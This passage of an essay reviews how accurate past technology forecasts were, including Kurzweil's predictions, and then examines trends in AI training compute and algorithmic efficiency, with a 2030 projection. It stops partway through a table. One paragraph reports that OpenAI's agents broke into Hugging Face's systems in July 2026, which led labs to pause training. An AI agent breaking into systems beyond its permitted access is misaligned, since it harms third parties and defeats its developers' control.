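But other fields had trends too. In *The future is not what it used to be*, an essay from the late 1990s, the economist John Kay looked back at the Hudson Institute's 1967 forecasts. He points out that travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and by jet, in six hours, in 1969. Thirty years later the flight still took about as long. Anyone who projected the historic pace of progress in transport, materials or drugs would have expected much more than happened, and Kay thinks the Hudson Institute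 did this. Its forecasters expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and interplanetary travel.

Extrapolation thus worked in one field and failed in several others. Albright advises forecasters to look for "sustained and continuing trends", but this doesn't help them work out which trends will continue. Past trends would not have led a forecaster in 1967 to favor chips over aircraft. Moore's 1965 graph had five points, while aircraft had been getting faster for more than half a century.

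### General statements and particular products

Three of the four best-rated forecasts are so general that many different futures would have fulfilled them. For example, computers could have become pervasive in business through payroll and stock control, even if no one had invented the spreadsheet or email. The forecast about lasers covers eight kinds of application, including welding and weapons.

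Some of the successful forecasts were specific, though, so vague wording can't account for all of the success. Satellite broadcasting to homes was among the forecasts on which Albright's judges agreed most. Rantanen's list of hits includes cheap home video recording. Kay credits the forecasters with predicting fax machines, real-time banking and credit systems, and personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones".

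Most of these correct, specific predictions were about things that some organisation was already doing at high expense. In 1967 television stations recorded programmes on videotape, and satellites relayed broadcasts between continents. The forecast was that households would be able to afford to do the same. A trend of falling costs is good evidence for that kind of claim, but much weaker evidence about uses that nobody has tried.

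Predictions of what computers would be used for could also go wrong because the forecaster had the wrong machine in mind. According to Kay, the Hudson Institute expected people to use a terminal attached to a huge central computer because it did not anticipate how small and cheap processors would become. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 the country had about 45 million, roughly 200 times as many.

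### Moore's home computer

Moore opened his 1965 article, which forecast 65,000 components on a chip, by predicting what integrated circuits would be used for. He wrote that they would lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and personal portable communications equipment. He added that an electronic wristwatch needed only a display. All of these arrived, but he gave no dates for them and thought the biggest potential lay in large systems, such as telephone exchanges and more powerful computers.

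Moore then forgot about the home computer. In a BBC interview quoted in *Moore's Law: 40 years old and still going strong*, he recalled that a young engineer at Intel came to him with the idea of building one. When Moore asked what anyone would use it for, the engineer's only suggestion was that a housewife could put her recipes on it.

His colleague Andy Grove, later Intel's chief executive, also "could not imagine anything except trivial applications" for Apple's early products, as he told a reporter in a story carried by LAist. Intel's microprocessors were then going into elevators, traffic lights and garage door openers, but the company later made its fortune from personal computers.

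In 1965 Moore could work out from the cost of components that households would one day be able to afford computers, but he had no comparable way to work out why they would want them. Although his forecast of the home computer was correct, it did not help him recognise the opportunity when an employee brought it to him.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text scanners and speech-recognition systems, made many more predictions than Moore and put dates on them. He bases them on the growth of computing power per dollar, which he believes continues exponentially as one technology replaces another. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years.

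Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an outside check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online, nine of whom returned ratings. The possible ratings were true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early had still rated a random sample. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, made a separate assessment. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements.

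Kurzweil had already scored himself twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his first count, from early 2010. His second is in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). In the table, "right" includes predictions he rated "essentially correct" and those the volunteers rated "weakly true". The percentages do not add up to 100 because some predictions were partly correct or impossible to decide.

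| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The same book yielded 108, 147 or 172 predictions, depending on who divided up the text, and the division affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counted as two predictions, the sentence scores 50%, even though its only surprising claim was wrong.

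Most of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' seems to come from how they read words like "common". He had predicted that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct because people wore music players on their sleeves and hearing aids contained processors. He also defends the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, though IEEE Spectrum calls them a niche product at the time. He scored predictions that were a few years late as essentially correct, arguing that he had made them for decades rather than single years.

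Outsiders are biased too. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might mark true statements false because they didn't know about the latest products. The two groups also differed by 12 points on the same year's predictions. But self-scoring usually seems to be generous. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines reports that he rated 66% of his own 1990s forecasts for 2025 as correct and another 22% as essentially correct.

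Armstrong considers even 30% well above chance, because the statements were so specific. That's plausible, but nobody asked other informed people in 1999 to forecast the same things, so there is no baseline. Albright's 45% also lacks one, as Muehlhauser notes. Without a baseline, a correct forecast of something obvious counts as much as one of something that hardly anyone expected.

The statements are also far from independent. In the 2019 round, the volunteers unanimously marked five statements false, and all five were about lifelike virtual presence or touch, so Kurzweil's one large mistake about virtual reality counted against him several times. A forecaster who is right about one underlying trend can likewise get several statements right.

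Kurzweil claims that price-performance is predictable, but not which project, company or technical standard will win. He also reports that computing per dollar followed his curves through 2008. If he is right, the main input to his forecasts behaved as expected, but the volunteers still judged more of his statements about 2009 false than true.

### Older and larger samples

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. This may be partly because knowing how a machine works is little help in predicting how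 people will respond to it.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) and her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology used a larger and more varied set of 769 forecasts, each made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents that included *The Year 2000*. The team could check 435 of them and analysed 423. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, which supports Albright's advice. Forecasts about the economy were less accurate than those about any other subject.

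Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. Her scoring rule probably explains much of this. For a forecast with a single target date, it allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, or three years either side for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. An earlier study by the same firm, on technology alone, had found that forecasts beyond ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. The team also could not check 43% of the usable forecasts, so the results probably over-represent subjects with good official statistics, such as population and food.

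The Bryce rules also distinguish between a device existing and its being in common use. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as fulfilled because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then does not.

### What a use depends on

A device that works will be widely used only if it is also cheap enough, compatible with other products, legal and appealing to buyers. If each of these four conditions independently has an 80% chance of being met, all four will be met only 41% of the time. A general forecast is safer because it can come true in several ways. Business use of computers didn't depend on any one program succeeding, but the forecast of automated grocery stores depended on shoppers wanting them. Kay wrote that such stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them.

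Price and government policy decided where people first went online. Admirers credit Kurzweil with foreseeing, in 1990, that the public would use computer networks for everyday tasks, but IEEE Spectrum points out that people in France already did. From 1981 France's government gave telephone subscribers free terminals for an online service called Minitel, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In the United States, about 40 commercial services had a total of 750,000 customers, and some charged up to $12 a minute. Most Americans came online only after the World Wide Web made networks cheaper and easier to use.

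Law can prevent a technology from being used even when engineers know how to make it work. Nuclear explosions can move earth, so whether the forecast of nuclear excavation came true depended less on physics than on what governments and neighbours would permit.

Forecasters also tend to assume that a new technology will replace an old one when the two in fact work together. Andrew Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways. Both their supporters and their opponents expected them to replace horses. But horses still carried goods and passengers to the station, and the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905. Similarly, people have predicted for about two centuries that better communications would reduce travel, but both have kept growing.

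Even the companies that sell a technology can misjudge what it is for. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, an essay on the history of technology forecasts, recounts that American telephone companies were irritated when women used the telephone for daily conversation, until they saw how profitable it was. Marconi developed wireless telegraphy in 1896 to send messages between two points. Mass broadcasting came more than two decades later, when manufacturers needed new customers because military demand had fallen after the First World War.

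Habit can delay a use of computers for years after the technology is ready. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. The software was available by then, but people still mostly met in person. In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices and schools, and for a time both predictions were close to true.

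## Training compute

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists for 2010 took about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (5 followed by 16 zeros). The largest it lists for 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶, ten billion times as much. A quantity that doubled every two years, as transistor counts did, would have grown about 170-fold in the same time. Developers reached these totals by buying more and faster chips and running them for longer, so the trend depends on budgets as much as on engineering. The best-known extrapolation of it failed mainly because budgets could not grow fast enough.

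### How researchers estimate it

Few developers publish the number of operations they used, so researchers usually have to work it out. The better method is to count the arithmetic. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, then about twice as much arithmetic to work out how each parameter should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

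training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only the parameters used count in the calculation.

If the developer keeps these numbers secret, researchers can start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

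Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked figures suggesting that it was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 95 days at 33% utilisation, that comes to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation of 30–50% gives 1.8 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

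Some estimates of training compute rely on guesses even about the hardware. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that his team estimated the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra by guessing how many chips Google had and how long it had used them. They then checked the estimate against the compute other models had needed to reach similar benchmark scores. Both methods gave around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five.

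Epoch AI's 90% bounds on training compute are a factor of 3 either way for estimates it calls confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, which include GPT-4. Errors of this size matter less for a long trend than for a single model. If the last point of a ten-year series is ten times too high, a true growth rate of 5x a year will look like 6.3x when calculated from the first and last points. Over two years, the same error would make it look like 16x.

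Dates are uncertain too. Outsiders rarely know when training began, so Epoch AI uses the date of public release. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies are testing internally may be two to four times larger than any public one.

### The doubling every 3.4 months

The fastest published trend comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually cited as "AI and Compute". AlexNet was an image-recognition network from 2012. AlphaGo Zero, which the laboratory DeepMind presented in October 2017, taught itself the board game Go and used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The trend line through the largest results between them doubles every 3.4 months, or grows about 11.5x a year. OpenAI later added older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, so growth sped up around 2012.

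A forecaster in 2018 who extended the trend line from AlphaGo Zero to the release of GPT-4, 65 months later, would have predicted 19.1 doublings, or growth of about 570,000 times. OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the forecast for the largest model of March 2023 would have been almost 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 140 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, or about 100 times using somewhat higher estimates for AlphaGo Zero. The forecast would therefore have been too high by a factor of at least 4,000.

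The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov's note *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimates that the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Continuing the trend in 2021 would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

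OpenAI made no forecast for 2023. It wrote that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would last. It warned only against being confident that the growth would stop soon, and even that warning proved misplaced.

### Why it failed

Cost was the most predictable obstacle to this growth. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable, and OpenAI also expected cost to set a limit eventually. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars. Chip performance per dollar was improving by about 35% a year, so by March 2023 a dollar would have bought only five times as much performance. For the trend to continue with runs of the same length, the cost of the hardware for a single run would have had to rise from, say, $5 million to more than $500 billion. The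 world was then spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

The choice of models also made the line too steep. OpenAI plotted selected results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute, according to the original chart's caption, which AI Impacts reproduces. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* puts the training compute of AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master at more than ten times that of any earlier model, and no other model used a similar amount until 2020. Most of their compute went into playing practice games to generate training data, which image and language models did not need to do.

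Epoch AI's current list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's figure, probably because it leaves out the practice games. Of the models on that list that predate OpenAI's analysis, the one that used the most compute is ResNeXt, an image-recognition network, at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. From AlexNet to ResNeXt, the record grew 5.8x a year. Extending that rate to March 2023 gives 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about twice the estimate for GPT-4. This isn't a fair backtest, because nobody in 2018 had an obvious reason to leave out AlphaGo Zero, the most celebrated result of the period. Still, the decision about what to count changed the forecast by a factor of nearly 2,000.

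OpenAI's data also covered only five years. Ending the same list in September 2016 instead of May 2018 raises the growth rate from 5.8x a year to 11x. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a larger count and found a doubling time of 3.7 months over the years OpenAI had covered, and 5.7 months over the decade to 2022. So most of the disagreement between the two teams came from the years and models they chose, not from how they estimated compute.

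Those five years were unusual as well. According to OpenAI, most results before 2014 used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), the largest runs of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, and new methods then let researchers spread the work over many more. Moving from a few chips to a few hundred costs little, but a field can do it only once. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) explains the slowdown the same way. Early experiments were small compared with the computers available, but runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI says it isn't confident in this explanation.

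### Four to five times a year

Later estimates agree much better with one another.

| Source | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected large results, 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models, 2010–2022 | 4x | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest models at any time, 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
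| Epoch AI | Frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or has many users. The last row covers the five largest language models at any given time and comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for this estimate.

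The agreement depends partly on which models are counted. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of the 4.2x figure, and including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x. They lower it because they come near the beginning of this series, whereas in 2018 they came at the end of the series and made growth look faster. Individual models also scatter widely around the trend line. In a regression on 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI found that time accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.60).

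Epoch AI tested the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, which matches the estimate for GPT-4, but that growth rate came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Those rates give forecasts of 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between them, but they differ by a factor of nearly nine after less than three years.

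The trend also held after publication, which is a better test. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future growth. The largest known training run was then Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Growth at the recommended rates would have brought the largest run to between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at 5.0 × 10²⁶. Without xAI's models, however, the largest known run would be OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025, at 2.1 × 10²⁶, and growth since Gemini Ultra would have been only 3.2x a year, below the recommended range.

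Training compute has grown surprisingly steadily, given that it depends on spending decisions by a few companies. Sevilla told Filan that wondering why keeps him awake at night. His best guess is that developers scale up in steps because a failed huge run would waste a lot of money, and each step teaches them what works at the next scale. Developers also benefit from waiting, because chips and methods keep getting better. These incentives make growth gradual, but they don't explain why compute grows by a factor of four or five a year instead of two or three.

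### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the length of the run, so its growth factor is the product of the growth factors of those three. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives figures for the first two. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips, each capable of 0.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The site that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in 2026, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Over four years, that is growth of about 2.1x a year in the number of chips and 1.7x a year in their speed.

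Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model training runs have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). Together, the three factors give growth of 5.0x a year (2.1 × 1.7 × 1.4), the same as the observed growth in compute. The match is this close partly by luck, because the chip counts are rough. But the number of chips is the largest of the three factors, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also names it as the most important source of growth since 2018.

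Improvements in chips and methods limit how long a training run is worth making. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can train for longer by starting earlier, but only with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g a year, a run of T years that ends on the chosen date delivers an amount of useful training proportional to T × e^(−gT). That amount is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The longest worthwhile run then lasts 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

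If training runs keep getting longer at the current rate, they will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute would grow by about 3.6x a year instead of 5x unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, but the rates above imply a share closer to a fifth.

For a developer's budget, it is more useful to divide the growth in training compute into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 3.5x a year for the cost of training and 1.49x a year for chip performance per dollar. Multiplied together, these give compute growth of 5.2x a year, with spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If costs kept growing 3.5x a year, a $1 billion training run in 2026 would be followed by a $150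 billion run in 2030.

The price-performance figure calls for some caution because the series starts in 2023 and covers little more than one change of chip generation. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The next change of generation could shift the average a good deal. Sevilla's figure for the previous ten years was 35%.

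### The supply of chips and money

The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT's success drove up demand for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

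The industry had some advantages in those years that it cannot use again. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making nearly 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. Later growth depends more on new equipment. In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that the bottleneck was the machinery that joins processors to their memory, not processor production.

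A developer can still outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, and the world's about 3x. If both companies grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, a combined share of 20% would rise to about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

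For total compute to grow 4x a year while chips improve 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it grew at that rate from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, somewhat less than a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

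This resembles Moore's 1995 calculation that chip sales would overtake the world economy if both kept to their trends. It rules out several more years of 4x growth across the whole industry in anything like today's economy, but it doesn't give a date for the slowdown, since investors can borrow and revenue may grow.

Construction gives an earlier warning than finance does. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so outsiders can see much of 2028's capacity in advance. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The next large step on its dashboard is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be growth of only about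 2.1x a year.

If Meta then used the whole site for one run lasting 8.6 months, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100 and 33% utilisation, the run would total about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It would finish in September 2028 with a third of the compute that a run would use by then if growth continued at 5x a year from Grok 4. Developers could make up the difference by linking several sites, by using less precise arithmetic that runs faster on the same chips, or by building a larger site that they have not announced.

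### Smaller models, missing models and paused runs

The trend in training compute has already become harder to interpret. Each of OpenAI's main GPT models up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Another step of that size would have put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, according to the publication Transformer, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

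Transformer gives two reasons for this. First, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, when it also needed GPUs for experiments and for serving users. Second, OpenAI had found that it could improve its models by training them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. For a time, this gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost.

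Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. If the first one comes at the start of that year, it will use less than three times the compute of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth will have been under 2x a year. The slowdown may be temporary, since the easy gains from reinforcement learning shrink as developers put more compute into it. Epoch AI's researchers thought in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than another year.

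Counting only pretraining would miss this shift, but Epoch AI's totals can include the later stage. It lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.4 × 10²⁴ for the model that DeepSeek built it from. No training total includes the compute used to run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x. Final training runs also make up only a minority of companies' research and development spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Total compute can therefore keep growing quickly even if the largest training run stops growing.

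Missing data are a bigger problem. Epoch AI says it has little information on closed models after early 2025. Its list contains no estimate for GPT-5 or for any model from 2026, and the largest training run on it is still Grok 4's. The 5x growth figure on the November 2026 dashboard therefore mostly reflects the years up to mid-2025. The published estimates don't show whether the trend has continued since then. If it has, some company has released a model trained with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If nobody has exceeded Grok 4, the record has grown by 3.1x a year since GPT-3.

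In 2026 laboratories also paused some training because of safety and security concerns. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training with tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

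If training compute grows 5x a year, a two-week delay lowers the compute expected on a given date by about 6%, too little for any outside estimate to detect. A one-year delay lowers it by a factor of five. Forecasters could not have predicted such delays, or how long they might last, from past chip counts or prices.

### A forecast for 2030

Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gives a rough idea of how uncertain a forecast for 2030 should be. The illustrative calculation below, which is not a published forecast, uses the largest run on Epoch AI's list at the end of each year from 2019 to 2025, with Grok 4 as the last value.

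Over those six years the record grew by factors of 2.8, 6.5, 1.4, 18.5, 1 and 10. The average is 4.1x a year, and the volatility is 1.15. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their 53 technologies gives a volatility of 1.09 for a technology that changes this fast. If the record kept growing at the average rate for five more years, it would reach 5.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. The 95% interval extends a factor of about 8,000 either way, so its lower end is far below the run xAI has already done.

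The interval is so wide because the formula treats each year's deviation from the trend as permanent, whereas a slow year in this series has tended to come before a fast one. Companies release record models at irregular intervals, and no company released one in 2024. The record grew much more steadily in two-year steps, by factors of 18, 25 and 10. Applied to those steps, the same formula gives an interval of a factor of about 73 either way. That interval is based on only three steps and doesn't include the errors in the compute estimates.

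The table compares this forecast with three simple paths that start from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Assumption | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth of 5x a year | 3.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Growth of 4x a year | 1.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Growth of 5x until May 2027, then 2.5x | 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Random walk, two-year steps | 5.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP (7.7 × 10²⁷ to 4.1 × 10³¹) |

In the third path, training runs stop getting longer in May 2027 and then use a constant share of new chips, whose computing power keeps growing 2.5x a year. This path ends with about a twelfth as much training compute as the first, which is well within the random-walk interval. Anyone who uses compute to predict when human-level AI will arrive should allow for at least that much uncertainty.

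Epoch AI's outlook is closer to the faster paths. On its November 2026 dashboard, it describes the growth in compute and cost as "set to continue through 2030". It was more doubtful in its May 2026 newsletter, where it expected that within a few years the leading companies would either slow down or take over most of the industry's chips.

On the fastest path, a training run of 3.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 450 million H100s if it lasted 8.6 months at 33% utilisation. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grows 2.5x a year, it will reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030, and that run would occupy almost a quarter of it. Grok 4's training run, spread over the same length of time, would have needed less than half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

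## Algorithmic efficiency

Developers can also improve a model by using algorithms that get better results from the same compute. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the training compute. Such savings multiply the effect of growth in training compute, so many forecasts of AI include a yearly rate for them. This rate is much harder to measure than compute because it depends on which algorithms are compared, on what task and at what scale.

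### Software before deep learning

In 2013, Katja Grace compared progress in six fields of software, including chess, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had. Most of the algorithmic gains came from small improvements, which made progress fairly smooth.

However, the rate within one field can change a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Successive versions of one program became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, doubling in speed about every eight months. From about 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made such programs only nine times faster, a doubling every six years. At the earlier rate, they would have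 become more than 100 million times faster over those 19 years. The two studies used different test problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Average speedups also obscure the problems that went from impractical to easy. Over 20 years, the time needed to solve 62% of the problems in one recent test set fell from more than 24 hours each to an average of 104 seconds.

Sherry and Thompson's 2021 survey, which Ho and colleagues summarise, covers more than 100 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. Many families stagnated while others improved enormously. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families improved faster than hardware did under Moore's law.

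Progress of this kind tends to come in jumps because a single discovery can bring a large gain all at once, with the size of the gain depending on the size of the problem. Suppose the best known method for a problem with n items takes n² steps, and someone finds one that takes n × log₂ n. The new method is about 100 times faster with 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster with a million.

### Two ways to measure progress in AI

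The direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a score and find the least compute needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They re-implemented popular open-source models and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The number of operations needed fell 44-fold over seven years, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. This method needs few assumptions, but it tracks a single score that soon becomes easy to reach.

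The statistical way is to collect models of many sizes and dates and fit a scaling law with an added term for time. Ho and colleagues did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They replaced the law's two inputs, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, with "effective" quantities that also grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

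Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress estimated from the fit. If the multiplier for parameters has reached 4, a new model with one billion parameters is equivalent to a model from the reference year with four billion. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

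Their preferred fit gives a doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Erdil and Besiroglu had already used this approach on ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

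*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with its combined capability score. It assumes that the score rises by a fixed amount, k, each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). To estimate k, its researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. If the score at fixed compute rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a given score falls each year by a factor of:

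e^(Δb / k)

With their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this is about 6x a year.

Some estimates are higher still. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year. The highest comes from Aaron Scher, who, like Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher estimated that the compute needed to match a capability an earlier model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, which is known as catch-up progress.

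The table converts these estimates to the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year.

| Source | Result held fixed | Fall per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score on ImageNet | 1.7x | not given | 16 months |
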